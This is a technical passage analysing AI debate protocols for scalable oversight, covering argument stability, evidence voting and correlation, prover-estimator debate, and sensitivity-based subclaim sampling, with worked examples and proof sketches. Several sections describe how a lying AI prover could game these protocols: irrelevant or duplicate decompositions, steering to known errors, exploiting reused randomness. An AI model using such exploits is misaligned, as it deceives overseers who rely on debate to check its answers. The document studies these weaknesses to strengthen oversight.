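The 15% figure comes from making two of the three papers, chosen at random, both wrong in 15% of cases, so that each paper is wrong 10% of the time. If any combination of errors could change the answer, the new $\rho$ is at least 1, because someone could always make those errors occur together with probability $\varepsilon$. No aggregator of interest therefore meets the preprint's requirement of $\tfrac{1}{2}$ under the new definition. An honest prover can no longer rely on errors shrinking as they pass up the tree, so the theory has to limit how fast they grow.

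### Arguments in which every step must hold

The 2025 definition of a stable argument required a claim's error to be smaller than the largest error among its subclaims. When a reader of Brown-Cohen and Irving's post asked what kind of claim might lack a stable argument, Beth Barnes answered that this definition excludes any argument in which errors can accumulate. Her examples were conjunctive arguments, which hold only if all their parts do, and proofs that need every step to be correct.

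The corrected definition does not exclude such arguments, but verifying them takes almost as much work as checking every step. The eight-step trace from the earlier examples has $\rho = 8$ as a single AND. Splitting it in half three times gives $\rho = 2$ at each split, but an error can double at every level, so $\rho$ over the whole tree is still $2 \times 2 \times 2 = 8$. A trace of a million steps has a $\rho$ of a million over the whole tree, however the prover divides it. Barnes's objection therefore still applies to long conjunctions.

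Li and colleagues consider the restriction natural because they would be suspicious of any argument that depends on fuzzy human judgement at every step and collapses if a single judgement is wrong. Their view is reasonable for a literature review but less reassuring for the contracts and pull requests that motivated the theory, where one misplaced comma or wrong library call can make the whole thing fail.

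In the 2026 version, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that machine-checked proofs could take over for claims that are precise enough. In a language such as Lean, a computer verifies every step of a proof, so a large $\rho$ does little harm because $\varepsilon$ is almost zero. Somebody still has to produce the whole proof, and a person has to judge whether the formal statement matches what people meant. This approach suits mathematical lemmas and some properties of code, but not the claim that a contract's clauses are all reasonable, because that claim is both conjunctive and a matter of judgement. The suggestion therefore answers Barnes for proofs but leaves out much of the work that people can't check by other means.

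In reply to Barnes, Irving said that besides being stable, the argument has to be compact, and the prover has to know the correct answers to its own subclaims. Without the last requirement, stability would be easy to achieve. One could encode a precise computation as a polynomial over a finite number system, so that a single error affects a large share of the values and any false claim leaves plenty of evidence against it. But the prover would then have to answer questions about values it cannot feasibly compute.

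Barnes also saw a trade-off between compactness and stability, since extra evidence makes an argument longer. She wrote that what matters is how quickly exploring the tree reveals which debater is dishonest. She thought it plausible that the honest debaters in the 2019 experiments could have found more stable arguments by relying on independent lines of evidence. Jacob Pfau, another commenter, proposed testing how often such arguments exist with questions like "does this textbook use theorem Y to prove theorem X?", where the debaters can see the textbook's proof but the judge cannot. A dishonest debater can offer a different, correct proof, so the honest one has to argue about which proof is natural or standard. Pfau was unsure what independent evidence for that would look like.

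### Votes among independent pieces of evidence

The preprint described a way to make an unstable argument stable, adapted from John von Neumann's 1956 method for building reliable circuits out of unreliable parts. Suppose a claim depends on ten requirements, joined by AND, and a person judges each from one piece of evidence that is misleading 10% of the time. If the errors are independent, at least one of the ten judgements is wrong 65% of the time. If the person instead judges each requirement by the majority of five independent pieces of evidence, a judgement is wrong only when at least three of the five are misleading, which happens about 0.9% of the time. The chance that any of the ten judgements is wrong then falls to about 8%, slightly below the 10% error rate of a single piece of evidence.

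The construction repeats this at every level of the tree. Each vote compares several copies of the argument below it, and each copy uses fresh evidence. If each vote compares $\kappa$ copies and the tree has depth $d$, every question at the bottom needs $\kappa^d$ pieces of evidence. With five copies per vote and a depth of four, that is $5^4 = 625$ pieces per question.

All this evidence has to be independent in the strong sense that each piece is very likely to give the right answer whatever answers the others give. Brown-Cohen and colleagues warned that the judge can't establish this by answering questions about the individual pieces, and that the protocol doesn't check it. For example, a person who looks at three pieces of evidence individually can't tell whether all three rely on the same source without knowing how the evidence was produced.

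Wrongly assuming independence also has worse consequences than wrongly assuming stability, because only completeness depends on stability. When the evidence isn't independent, the vote can give a different answer from the question it replaced, and the debate then correctly confirms the vote's answer, which is wrong for the original question. The preprint therefore said that safety requires independence if stability is obtained by voting.

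### Evidence with a shared blind spot

A forum post, *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, considers what happens when the pieces of evidence are not independent. Suppose all the evidence for a requirement relies on one flawed dataset, which misleads every piece at once with probability $p$ and otherwise misleads none. Each piece is then wrong with probability $p$, as it would be if the errors were independent, so testing the pieces one at a time doesn't reveal the shared flaw. But the vote is also wrong with probability $p$, however many pieces there are. With $p = 1\%$, a vote of five independent pieces would be wrong about once in 100,000 cases, compared with once in 100 if they all rely on the flawed dataset.

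The post is right about this part of the calculation but wrong to call the shared blind spot the worst possible case. When all five pieces fail together, two of the failures don't affect the result, since three are enough to make the vote wrong. If three randomly chosen pieces fail together instead, in $\tfrac{5}{3}p$ of cases, each piece is still wrong with probability $p$, but the vote is wrong with probability $\tfrac{5}{3}p$. For large votes, the highest possible error probability is just under $2p$.

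The post derives its conclusion from Cantelli's inequality, which uses a quantity's variance to bound how often it strays far from its average. The inputs are the error rate $p$ and the correlation between pairs of errors. At full correlation, the bound is $4p(1-p)$, or nearly 4% for $p = 1\%$. The true figure is exactly 1%, because the votes are then all right or all wrong. For large votes, the bound is accurate only up to a correlation of about one half.

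The post also underrates small correlations when it converts them into an effective number of votes. A correlation of 0.01 makes the average of many votes vary about as much as the average of 100 independent ones, but it doesn't make a wrong majority equally unlikely. With an error rate of 1%, 100 independent votes would practically never produce a wrong majority, whereas votes with a correlation of 0.01 could share a rare blind spot that makes each of them slightly worse than a coin toss. Cantelli's bound then allows the majority to be wrong about four times in 10,000, however many votes there are.

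As a partial defence, the post proposes estimating the correlation from many past debates with the same prover and not trusting a vote when the possible failure rate is too high. A patient prover could first build up a clean record, as the post acknowledges. A prover, or a family of similar models, may also use evidence with the same flaw in several parts of the tree, and that flaw then overturns many votes at once.

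The corrected definition of stability already allows for the worst of these patterns. A unanimous vote of five has $\rho = \tfrac{5}{3}$, the same factor as the worst case above. Under this definition, voting can't create stability unless one assumes independence. An AND over ten true requirements has $\rho = 10$. If five unanimous pieces of evidence vote on each requirement, $\rho$ rises to $10 \times \tfrac{5}{3}$, or about 17, because the worst pattern needs only three errors among the fifty pieces, all in one vote. The July 2026 version no longer includes the construction.

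A prover then needs a question that is already stable, such as one on which a large literature agrees by a wide margin. Even there, $\rho$ limits only the damage from answers that differ from the judge's. If the judge accepts all 66 supporting papers because they share a mistake the judge can't see, those answers all count as correct under the theory, and no value of $\rho$ protects the claim.

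## Prover-estimator debate: soundness on average

In prover-estimator debate, the opponent says how likely each subclaim is to be true, without having to find the false one. The papers therefore call it the estimator. The prover chooses which subclaim to debate next and can earn more by showing that one of the estimator's probabilities is wrong. If an argument has a flaw that neither debater can locate, the estimator can spread its doubt over all the subclaims, and the prover doesn't know which probability to challenge.

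### The rules

In the July 2026 version of the protocol by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the prover first answers the question yes or no. The estimator then gives a probability that the correct answer is yes. The protocol randomly draws yes with that probability and no otherwise, and the prover earns $1/\rho^{d+1}$ if the draw matches its answer. As before, $d$ is the depth of the tree and $\rho$ limits how much an error can grow as it passes up one level.

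From there the debate works down the tree, from the original claim at level $d$ to a leaf at level 0. At every level $k$ above the leaf:

1. The prover says whether the estimator's probability for the current claim, $p_k$, is too low ($s_k = 1$), about right ($s_k = 0$) or too high ($s_k = -1$).
2. The prover splits the claim into $q$ subclaims.
3. The estimator gives a probability for every possible combination of answers to the subclaims.
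4. The protocol draws one combination at random from these probabilities, and the aggregator turns it into an answer $m_k$ to the current claim. The prover earns
$$\frac{s_k\,(m_k - p_k)}{\rho^k}.$$
5. The prover picks the subclaim to debate next. The estimator's overall probability for that subclaim becomes $p_{k-1}$.

At the leaf, the prover again says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low, and the judge's verdict replaces $m_k$. The judge sees only the pieces of proof the prover supplies in fresh sessions. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains.

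The estimator has to give probabilities for combinations of subclaims because their separate probabilities don't determine the result. If two subclaims each have an 80% chance of being true, the chance that both are true could be anywhere from 60% to 80%.

Above the leaf, the rewards depend on how the estimator's probabilities compare with each other, not with the truth. If the estimator gives a claim 60% and then gives its subclaims probabilities that imply the claim is true 80% of the time, a prover who said "too low" gains from the difference. In the version in Brown-Cohen and Irving's June 2025 post, the judge had to decide in every round whether the probabilities were consistent. In the July 2026 protocol, the random draw and the aggregator do this, so the judge is needed only at the leaf. The stakes also grow more slowly. The preprint's proof multiplied them by $8/\varepsilon$ at each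 level, which is 80 when $\varepsilon$ is 10%, and the new proof multiplies them by $\rho$.

### A debate over four steps

In one example, a four-step program trace is split in half twice, so $q = 2$ and $d = 2$. The aggregator is AND, and $\rho = 2$. The stakes are $\tfrac{1}{8}$ for the opening answer, $\tfrac{1}{4}$ and $\tfrac{1}{2}$ for the two splits, and 1 at the leaf.

Suppose all four steps are correct and the prover says so, but the estimator gives the claim only a 60% probability. To stay consistent with that estimate, the estimator spreads its doubt across the four steps so that each step gets as little as possible. The prover responds each time that the probability is too low.

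| Stage | Estimator's probabilities | Prover's average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Opening: steps 1 to 4 | 60% | $\tfrac{1}{8} \times 0.6 = 0.075$ |
| Split into steps 1–2 and steps 3–4 | 80% each, 60% for both | $\tfrac{1}{4} \times (0.6 - 0.6) = 0$ |
| Split of steps 3–4 into step 3 and step 4 | 90% each, 80% for both | $\tfrac{1}{2} \times (0.8 - 0.8) = 0$ |
| Judge finds step 4 correct | 90% | $1 \times (1 - 0.9) = 0.1$ |

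The zeros are averages over the random draw. At the first split, the prover gains 0.1 in 60% of draws and loses 0.15 in the other 40%.

The prover earns 0.175 in total. If the estimator had given the true claim 100% from the start, the prover would have earned 0.125, so the estimator lost 0.05 by doubting the claim. The estimator halved its error at each split, from 40% to 20% to 10%, without contradicting itself. But the stakes doubled each time, so it lost as much from the remaining 10% error at the leaf as it would have lost from the original 40% at the first split. The stakes grow by a factor of $\rho$ to offset this shrinking error.

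### A flaw that neither debater can find

Now suppose exactly one of the four steps is wrong. Both debaters know this, but neither knows which step it is. The prover claims that the whole trace is correct. In the original form of debate, an opponent who guesses would miss the error three times in four, and the prover would win those debates.

Here the estimator gives the top claim 0%, so the prover earns nothing from its opening answer. At the first split, the estimator says that exactly one half is wrong, and that it is equally likely to be either. The AND always returns 0, as the estimator predicted, so the prover again earns nothing. Suppose the prover moves to steps 3–4, which now have a 50% chance of being correct. The estimator gives a 50% chance that both steps are correct, 25% that only step 3 is wrong and 25% that only step 4 is wrong. Its probabilities are still consistent with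 each other. Step 4 then goes to the judge with an estimated 75% chance of being correct.

If the prover says "too low" and step 4 is correct, it earns 0.25. If step 4 is wrong, it loses 0.75. Over many questions in which the error is equally likely to be anywhere, the average is

$$\tfrac{3}{4} \times 0.25 - \tfrac{1}{4} \times 0.75 = 0.$$

Saying "too high" also gains the prover nothing on average. The prover therefore cannot benefit from the lie, even though the judge never sees the error in most of these debates.

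A single debate can still reward lying more than honesty. On three questions out of four, the lying prover ends with 0.25, twice what an honest prover earns from an accurate estimator. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe the payoff as imperfectly correlated with correctness. It suits training, where a model learns from its average reward over many questions, but a company deciding whether to merge a particular pull request can't rely on the payoff from one debate.

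The balance also depends on the prover not knowing where the error is. If the prover knows that step 4 is wrong and the estimator doesn't, the prover can steer the debate to step 4 and say that 75% is too high. It then earns 0.75 by exposing an error in its own argument, since the rules don't require its later statements to support its opening answer.

When a reader of the Brown-Cohen and Irving post asked about this case, Irving replied that the two debaters must be similar models with the same heuristics, and that it helps if the estimator can see the prover's thoughts or context. He expected a much stronger prover to find arguments that it can navigate but the estimator can't defend against. Training both roles from one model makes the assumption more plausible, but a model can still behave differently in the two roles.

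### What the theorem guarantees

Theorem 6.1 turns these examples into two bounds. Let $\mu$ be the distribution over questions and $V(x)$ the prover's total reward on question $x$.

For completeness, the theorem assumes that the prover can work out a valid decomposition, the correct answer to every subclaim and the right pieces of one proof, on all but a fraction $\gamma$ of questions. It also assumes that the decomposition is $\rho$-stable on all but a fraction $\gamma$. An honest prover then earns, on at least a fraction $1 - 2\gamma$ of questions,

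$$\mathbb{E}[V(x)] \geq \frac{1}{\rho^{d+1}},$$

whatever the estimator does and however much computing power it has. The average here is only over the protocol's random draws, so completeness holds for each of these questions separately.

For soundness, fix any strategy for the prover. For every $\eta > 0$, there is an estimator of limited size against which the prover's average reward satisfies

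$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mu}[V(x)] \leq \frac{\Pr[\text{the prover's answer is correct}]}{\rho^{d+1}} + \eta.$$

This average also runs over the questions. The theorem doesn't require the prover's arguments to be stable here, or anyone to be able to answer the prover's subclaims.

In the four-step example, an honest prover earns a reward of at least 0.125. A prover who is right on 80% of questions earns at most $0.1 + \eta$. So if $\eta = 0.01$ and a prover earns 0.12 on average against the theorem's estimator, it must be right on at least 88% of questions, since $8 \times (0.12 - 0.01) = 0.88$. This inference fails if the estimator in training is worse, because the prover may then be earning its reward from the estimator's mistakes.

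The difference between honest and dishonest rewards shrinks with depth. With $\rho = 4$ and $d = 6$, an honest prover is guaranteed only 1/16,384 (about 0.00006). This is still much better than the one-in-a-million chance that an opponent would find a single flaw by picking at random among ten subclaims at each level. Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that training needs on the order of $\rho^d$ debates to get a useful signal, compared with $q^d$ for random choices.

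Beth Barnes praised the technical work in a comment under the Brown-Cohen and Irving post. But she didn't think it should change anyone's mind much about whether obfuscation is a problem for recursive methods, and she didn't think the protocol solved her original examples.

The primality example supports her view. Suppose a number with about 2,048 bits is prime, and the prover argues for this by halving the range of possible factors 1,024 times. Every subclaim is true, and $\rho = 2$ at each split, so the theorem guarantees the honest prover a reward of $2^{-1025}$, which is too small for any training process to detect. Although a lying prover no longer gains from such an argument, an honest prover can't use it either.

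### Why an honest prover always earns something

The completeness proof tracks the estimator's error down the tree. Let $e_k$ be the distance between $p_k$ and the correct answer (0 or 1) to the claim at level $k$. An honest prover correctly names the direction of the error and always moves to the subclaim with the largest error. That error is $e_{k-1}$, so every other subclaim at that split has an error of at most $e_{k-1}$.

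By stability, the aggregator's answer is then wrong with probability at most $\rho e_{k-1}$. If the estimator's probabilities for the subclaims were exactly right, the prover would earn $e_k/\rho^k$ at level $k$. Errors in the subclaims can reduce this, but only so far:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{reward at level } k] \geq \frac{e_k - \rho e_{k-1}}{\rho^k} = \frac{e_k}{\rho^k} - \frac{e_{k-1}}{\rho^{k-1}}.$$

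When we add up the levels, each negative term cancels the positive term of the level below:

$$\left(\frac{e_d}{\rho^d} - \frac{e_{d-1}}{\rho^{d-1}}\right) + \left(\frac{e_{d-1}}{\rho^{d-1}} - \frac{e_{d-2}}{\rho^{d-2}}\right) + \cdots + \left(\frac{e_1}{\rho} - e_0\right) = \frac{e_d}{\rho^d} - e_0.$$

At the leaf, the judge gives the correct answer, so the prover earns exactly $e_0$, and the last negative term disappears too. The opening draw matches the prover's correct answer with probability $1 - e_d$. The total is therefore at least

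$$\frac{1 - e_d}{\rho^{d+1}} + \frac{e_d}{\rho^d} \geq \frac{1}{\rho^{d+1}},$$

because $\rho$ is at least 1. For the four-step debate, $e_d = 0.4$ and the left side is 0.175, exactly what the prover earned.

In the printed proof, the term for the lowest level of this sum seems to have the wrong sign and index. With the correct term, the sum still gives the bound in the theorem.

The sum also shows how an unstable argument fails. If a claim's answer can change with probability $10\varepsilon$ when each subclaim is off by $\varepsilon$, an estimator can be off by 50% on the claim and only 5% on each subclaim without contradicting itself. If the stakes only double one level down, the prover can then recover only a fifth of what the first error should have earned it.

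### Probabilities that the prover cannot tell from the truth

Soundness requires an estimator that a lying prover can't exploit, but the estimator doesn't have to be accurate on each question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues adapt outcome indistinguishability from a 2021 paper by Dwork and colleagues. It resembles calibration in weather forecasting. If it rains on 70% of the days for which a forecaster gives a 70% chance, nobody can profit by always betting on rain at those odds. Outcome indistinguishability is stronger because it also requires that a certain class of bettors can't profit by choosing which days to bet on.

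Let $g(x)$ be the correct answers to the subclaims and $h(x)$ the estimator's probabilities for all combinations of answers. A test $f$ takes the question, a combination of answers $z$ and the estimator's probabilities, and returns a number between $-1$ and 1. The estimator is indistinguishable from the truth, up to $\delta$, if every test in a chosen family gives

$$\Big|\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\; z \sim g(x)}\big[f(x, z, h(x))\big] - \mathbb{E}_{x,\; z \sim h(x)}\big[f(x, z, h(x))\big]\Big| < \delta.$$

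On average over questions, a test in the family gives nearly the same result whether $z$ holds the correct answers or a random draw from the estimator. The family contains all small computations that query the prover's strategy a few times, so it covers the ways this prover chooses subclaims and directions.

To show that such an estimator exists, the proof builds one by gradient descent, a method that improves a guess through many small corrections. It starts with an estimator that gives every combination of answers the same probability. If some test distinguishes the estimator from the truth by at least $\delta$, the proof shifts the probabilities slightly in the direction the test indicates, then adjusts them so they still add up to 1. It repeats this until no test in the family succeeds.

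Suppose the subclaims all have the form "this function is correct", and 90% of them are true. The construction starts by giving each subclaim a probability of 50%. A prover who always says "too low" would then gain 0.4 on average, so the probabilities go up. A prover might still gain by saying "too low" for short functions and "too high" for long ones, in which case the next corrections raise the probabilities for short functions and lower them for long ones. The process ends when no such rule works. Some functions with a probability of 90% may still be broken, but the prover can't exploit this if neither debater can recognise which ones.

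The number of corrections can't be large, because a standard result about gradient descent bounds the average success of the tests over $T$ corrections. With $2^q$ combinations of answers, this bound is $3\sqrt{2^q/T}$. Every correction came from a test that succeeded by at least $\delta$, so

$$\delta \leq 3\sqrt{\frac{2^q}{T}}, \quad \text{and therefore} \quad T \leq \frac{9 \cdot 2^q}{\delta^2}.$$

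With two subclaims and $\delta = 0.01$, at most 360,000 corrections are needed. The finished estimator is a circuit that starts from equal probabilities and replays all the corrections for the question at hand.

Nobody can run this construction, because checking whether a test succeeds requires comparing the estimator with the correct answers, which may take exponential computation. The proof shows only that a suitable estimator of limited size exists for each prover, and leaves open whether training would find it. In a comment on the Brown-Cohen and Irving post, Jacob Pfau suggested that Barnes might hold her view because she already saw obfuscation as a problem only for completeness, or because she thought the refutation was inefficient and the existence of small circuits was too weak a result to matter in practice. Barnes replied that she had always thought of obfuscation as a completeness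 problem.

### How large the estimator has to be

The size of the estimator in Theorem 6.1 is

$$O\!\left(\frac{q\,2^{3q}\,n\,d^2}{\eta^2}\right),$$

where $n$ is the length of the question and each part of the circuit may consult the prover's strategy. The exponential factor comes from the combinations of answers. The number of corrections grows with $2^q$, each correction has to update $2^q$ probabilities, and a test may have to read all $2^q$ of them.

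| Subclaims per claim ($q$) | $2^{3q}$ |
|---|---|
| 2 | 64 |
| 3 | 512 |
| 10 | about a billion |
| 99 | about $10^{89}$ |

Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat $q$ as a constant, so this factor doesn't grow with the length of the question. But their example of a stable argument is a vote among many studies. A vote among 99 papers has a $\rho$ of about 4, as completeness requires, but an estimator as large as the one in the theorem would be impossible to build.

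The term $\eta$ must be smaller than $1/\rho^{d+1}$, or a prover who lies on every question could earn as much as an honest one. The equilibrium theorem sets $\eta = \varepsilon/\rho^{d+1}$ for a small $\varepsilon$, which makes the estimator's size grow as $\rho^{2(d+1)}$. A tree of depth $d$ has $q^d$ leaves, so when $d$ is large, the bound can improve on checking every leaf only if $\rho$ is below the square root of $q$.

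Even then, the saving appears only for very large trees. With $q = 10$, $\rho = 4$, $d = 6$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the expression is about $10^{22}$ times $n$, ignoring the constant factor in the $O$. The tree has only a million leaves, so writing them all out and using doubly-efficient debate would take far less computation. The formula is an upper bound, and a trained network might estimate well with much less computation, but the theorem doesn't show that it would. The claim that the estimator needs effort comparable to the prover's therefore holds only asymptotically, with $q$ fixed.

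One advantage of the bound by Brown-Cohen and colleagues is that it doesn't depend on the number of possible provers. A related 2022 construction by Dwork and colleagues depends less strongly on the number of combinations, but its size grows with the logarithm of the number of possible provers, which for a neural network is about the number of weights.

### From indistinguishability to the soundness bound

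With such an estimator, the prover's reward is easy to bound one stage at a time. At the opening, the estimator's draw is almost as likely to match the prover's answer as the correct answer is. The prover's average opening reward is therefore at most

$$\frac{\Pr[\text{the prover's answer is correct}]}{\rho^{d+1}} + \delta.$$

This is the only stage at which the prover earns more for a correct answer than for a wrong one. The proof shows in two steps that the prover earns almost nothing at every later level.

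The reward at level $k$ is itself a test, because it depends on the question, the drawn answers and the estimator's probabilities. The proof can therefore replace the drawn answers with the correct answers to the subclaims, and the average reward changes by less than $\delta$. Given correct answers to the subclaims, the aggregator returns the correct answer to the current claim. If $c_k$ is that claim and $L(c_k)$ its correct answer, the reward becomes

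$$\frac{s_k\,\big(L(c_k) - p_k\big)}{\rho^k}.$$

This is a bet that the truth about $c_k$ lies above or below the estimator's probability for it. The estimator gave that probability one round earlier, when $c_k$ was one of several subclaims, and the prover picked $c_k$ from them. Picking a subclaim and betting on it is again a test, so it gains less than $\delta$ on average. The prover therefore earns less than $2\delta$ at each level. The total over all levels is of order $d\delta$, so setting $\delta$ to about $\eta/d$ gives the bound in the theorem.

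The prover kept earning these zeros in the four-step example with the hidden error, even though the estimator never located the error.

### When the subclaims have nothing to do with the claim

The second move relies on the aggregator returning the correct answer to the current claim (Equation 9 in the proof by Brown-Cohen and colleagues). It does so if the prover's decomposition is valid, but the printed rules don't seem to ensure that. The following is a reading of those rules, not an established error.

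Take the four-step trace again, and suppose that both debaters know step 3 is wrong. The prover claims that the trace is correct, and the estimator gives the claim 0%. The prover says "too low", and instead of splitting the trace into its two halves, it submits the subclaim "steps 1 to 2 are correct" twice. Both copies are true, so the estimator gives them 100%. The AND returns 1, and the prover earns

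$$\tfrac{1}{4} \times (1 - 0) = \tfrac{1}{4}.$$

From then on, the prover says "about right" and earns nothing more. In general, it earns $1/\rho^d$ from this lie, $\rho$ times what an honest prover earns from an accurate estimator.

The estimator can reduce the loss but can't avoid it. If it gives the false claim a probability $p$, the prover earns $p/8$ from the opening and $(1-p)/4$ from the split. The estimator does best with $p = 1$, and the prover still earns $\tfrac{1}{8}$. If the estimator doubts the true subclaims instead, the prover can move to one of them and win more at the leaf. The completeness proof shows why no estimator can do better. Once the prover has replaced the false claim with true subclaims, it can play exactly as an honest prover would, with the same guarantee of $1/\rho^{d+1}$. A prover that does this on every question has no correct answers, so by the soundness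 bound it should earn at most $\eta$.

In the printed protocol, the prover submits its subclaims "to claim" that the aggregator's result is the correct answer to the current claim, but no later step checks this. The aggregator receives the original question, the subclaims and their answers, but not the claim that the prover is splitting, so below the top level it can't tell whether the subclaims are relevant. The estimator can't object either, because it can only give probabilities. Brown-Cohen and colleagues discuss provers who submit incorrect decompositions, but they describe these decompositions as unstable, with subclaims that are hard to answer. They may have assumed that decompositions are valid, since their definition of a recursive decomposition describes how the correct answers at one level support those above.

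An invalid decomposition has to count against the prover whichever direction the prover named. Giving the aggregator the current claim and having it return 0 for an invalid decomposition wouldn't ensure this, because a prover could then attack a true claim. If the estimator assigns the claim a probability of 100%, the prover can say "too high" and submit irrelevant subclaims. The aggregator then returns 0, and the prover earns the same $1/\rho^d$.

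In the later protocol by Li and colleagues, a prover loses at once if the aggregator rejects its decomposition. This rule would repair Equation 9 if the loss outweighed anything the prover had earned so far, for example by setting its total reward to $-1$. The aggregator would also have to see the current claim, as it does in their protocol, and somebody would have to judge whether each decomposition is valid. The stability condition can't replace this check, because the soundness half of the theorem has to cover provers who ignore stability, and the duplicate subclaims above meet the condition anyway.

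### Which proof a leaf question refers to

Equation 10 applies the same argument to the leaf, replacing the judge's verdict on the prover's pieces of proof with "the correct answer" to the leaf question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues justify this by arguing that the fresh sessions force the prover's pieces to come from one string. But a true claim can have many proofs, and a prover can give a consistent string that proves nothing. The equation holds only if "the correct answer" refers to the prover's own string, which is again an interpretation of the proof.

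The triangle from the colouring example shows the difference. Its three vertices can be validly coloured with three colours. Suppose the correct answers refer to the colouring with A blue, B green and C red. The correct answer for the edge AB is then yes, and an accurate estimator gives yes a probability of nearly 100%. In its fresh sessions, however, the prover always says that A and B are both red, so its answers are perfectly consistent. It steers the debate to AB and says the estimate is "too high", and the judge rejects the edge. The prover earns 1, the largest reward at any stage, by giving a bad proof of a true claim.

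The estimator can prevent this by predicting whether the prover's own colouring passes at AB. The soundness proof allows this because the estimator can consult the prover's strategy. But then the correct answers higher up must also refer to the prover's colouring. At the top, the claim "three colours are enough" is true, while "the prover's colouring is valid" is false. If the estimator gives the top claim 100%, the prover can say "too high" at the first split and earn $1/\rho^d$. If the estimator gives it 0%, a prover who wrongly answers that three colours are not enough earns the full opening reward of $1/\rho^{d+1}$.

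The conflict can't arise when the claim is false. The graph with four vertices, all connected to each other, can't be coloured with three colours, so the prover's colouring must fail at some edge. "Three colours are enough" and "the prover's colouring is valid" are then both false, and a valid tree gives the same answer under either reading. With a rule against invalid decompositions, the proof therefore seems to work for a prover who wrongly answers yes, and the difficulty is with provers who wrongly answer no.

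The theorem's class of problems suggests a fix. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider only questions where a "no" answer also has a checkable proof, so a prover who answers no could be required to defend such a proof. The estimator's first probability could then be for "the prover's proof of its own answer is valid". A wrong answer, whether yes or no, has no valid proof, so an accurate estimator would give it close to 0%, and the prover would earn almost nothing. In the printed protocol, the estimator instead gives the probability that the answer is yes, whichever answer the prover gave.

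## Sampling subclaims by sensitivity: soundness on every question

In prover-estimator debate, the estimator has to guess how likely each subclaim is to be true. Li and colleagues found that the opponent doesn't need these guesses if the prover first states an answer to every subclaim. The opponent then works out which combinations of wrong answers could make a false claim look true, and draws a subclaim at random, with probabilities chosen so that each such combination has a reasonable chance of containing it.

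### The rules

The parties agree beforehand on the aggregator, the depth $d$ and a cap $\rho$ on how sensitive each split may be. The prover answers the original question yes or no. At every level above the leaf:

1. The prover splits the current claim into $q$ subclaims and states a yes-or-no answer to each. It loses if the aggregator rejects the split, or if the stated answers imply a different answer to the claim from the one the prover gave.
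2. The opponent computes the fractional block sensitivity of the split at the prover's stated answers. If this exceeds $\rho$, the prover loses.
3. Otherwise, the opponent draws a subclaim at random, and the prover has to defend the answer it has just stated. The chance of drawing subclaim $i$ is
$$p_i = \frac{t_i}{t_1 + \cdots + t_q},$$
where the $t_i$ are the weights from the dual linear program.

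At the leaf, the judge answers the question, and the prover wins if its own answer matches.

The sensitivity depends only on the aggregator and the stated answers, so anyone can recompute it, and an opponent can't win by wrongly calling a sturdy argument fragile. The prover must state its answers before the draw and must not be able to predict which subclaims will be drawn. If a developer reused the same random numbers in every debate, a model could learn which subclaims are never drawn and give false answers to those.

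### One paper out of sixty-six

In the vote among papers from Li and colleagues, suppose the prover says that two thirds of the papers are correct and support the statistical assumption. If the assumption fails, at most half of the papers are correct and support it, so the prover has wrongly counted at least a sixth of all the papers in favour. The opponent draws one paper at random from the two thirds counted in favour, so it has at least a 1/4 chance of drawing a wrongly counted one. It doesn't draw from the remaining third, because wrongly counting a paper against the assumption can't help a false "yes".

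With 99 papers and a cap of 4, the prover has to claim that at least 66 are in favour, since 65 would give a sensitivity of $\tfrac{65}{16}$, just over the cap. A prover who claims 50 loses before any paper is checked. Claiming more than 66 makes a lie easier to catch, so a lying prover does best to claim exactly 66, the fewest the cap allows. If it claims all 99 when there is no majority in favour, at least 50 of its answers are false, and a single draw finds a false answer more than half the time.

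The opponent draws every subclaim with equal odds in a vote, but some other arguments need unequal odds. Suppose the assumption holds if the agent used the dataset it names and at least two of three papers support the assumption, and the prover answers yes to all four subclaims. If the assumption is false, the prover has lied about the dataset or about at least two papers. The linear program gives the dataset a weight of 1 and each paper a weight of $\tfrac{1}{2}$, so the opponent draws the dataset 40% of the time and each paper 20% of the time. One draw then catches a lie with probability at least 40% in either case. If the opponent drew all four subclaims equally often, it would catch a lie about the dataset alone only 25% of the time.

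### How a false answer leads to a false leaf

Li and colleagues show that a prover who answers the original question wrongly loses with probability at least $1/\rho^d$, whatever its strategy (Theorem 4.2). They prove this by following the wrong answer down one level at a time.

Let $\hat{x}$ be the current claim, and suppose the prover's answer $a$ differs from the correct answer $L(\hat{x})$. Let $\phi$ be the aggregator for this split, $z$ the prover's answers to the subclaims, and $g$ the correct answers.

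1. Let $B$ be the set of subclaims that the prover answers wrongly, those with $z_i \neq g_i$. This step requires every subclaim to have a correct answer.
2. The prover has passed the consistency check, so $\phi(z) = a$. The decomposition is valid, so $\phi(g) = L(\hat{x})$, which is not $a$.
3. Each answer is either yes or no, so flipping the answers in $B$ turns $z$ into $g$ and changes the aggregator's result. $B$ is therefore a sensitive block.
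4. The weights in every sensitive block add up to at least 1. Because the prover has passed the sensitivity check, all the weights together add up to at most $\rho$.

The opponent's chance of drawing a wrongly answered subclaim is therefore

$$\Pr[\text{draw in } B] = \frac{\sum_{i \in B} t_i}{\sum_i t_i} \geq \frac{1}{\rho}.$$

If it draws one, the prover is again defending a wrong answer, and the same reasoning applies one level down. After $d$ splits, the debate has reached a wrongly answered leaf with probability at least $1/\rho^d$, unless the prover has already lost by failing a check. By assumption, the judge answers the leaf correctly, so the prover loses.

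The opponent doesn't have to know what $B$ is. An obfuscated argument works by making the false subclaim hard to find, which doesn't matter here because nobody looks for it. The proof also holds even if the prover has unlimited computing power and invents each new split after seeing the previous draw.

Step 2 fails for the pull request that the prover defends with "it compiles" and "it passes the test I wrote". Both answers are correct, so $B$ is empty and no draw can expose the lie. The aggregator therefore has to compare the subclaims with the claim the prover is splitting and reject splits like this one. Step 1 fails if a subclaim's meaning depends on who attacks it, as with "the iceberg", because no fixed $g_i$ exists to compare with $z_i$.

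An honest prover wins every debate, whatever the opponent does, if it can work out the splits in some tree for the question, it knows the correct answer at every node, and the sensitivity stays within the cap at every split (Theorem 4.1). Its answers then pass both checks and match the judge's. It only has to split claims and answer subclaims along the path the debate takes, so with 99 subclaims per split and five levels it states 495 answers per debate.

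### A thousand debates or 9.5 billion leaves

A loss therefore shows that the prover's answer was wrong or that the prover had no suitable argument. A single win is much weaker evidence, because with $\rho = 4$ and $d = 5$ the theorem guarantees only a 1 in $4^5 = 1{,}024$ chance that a liar loses a given debate. To settle a particular question, the judge needs to see many debates about it and accept the answer only if the prover wins them all.

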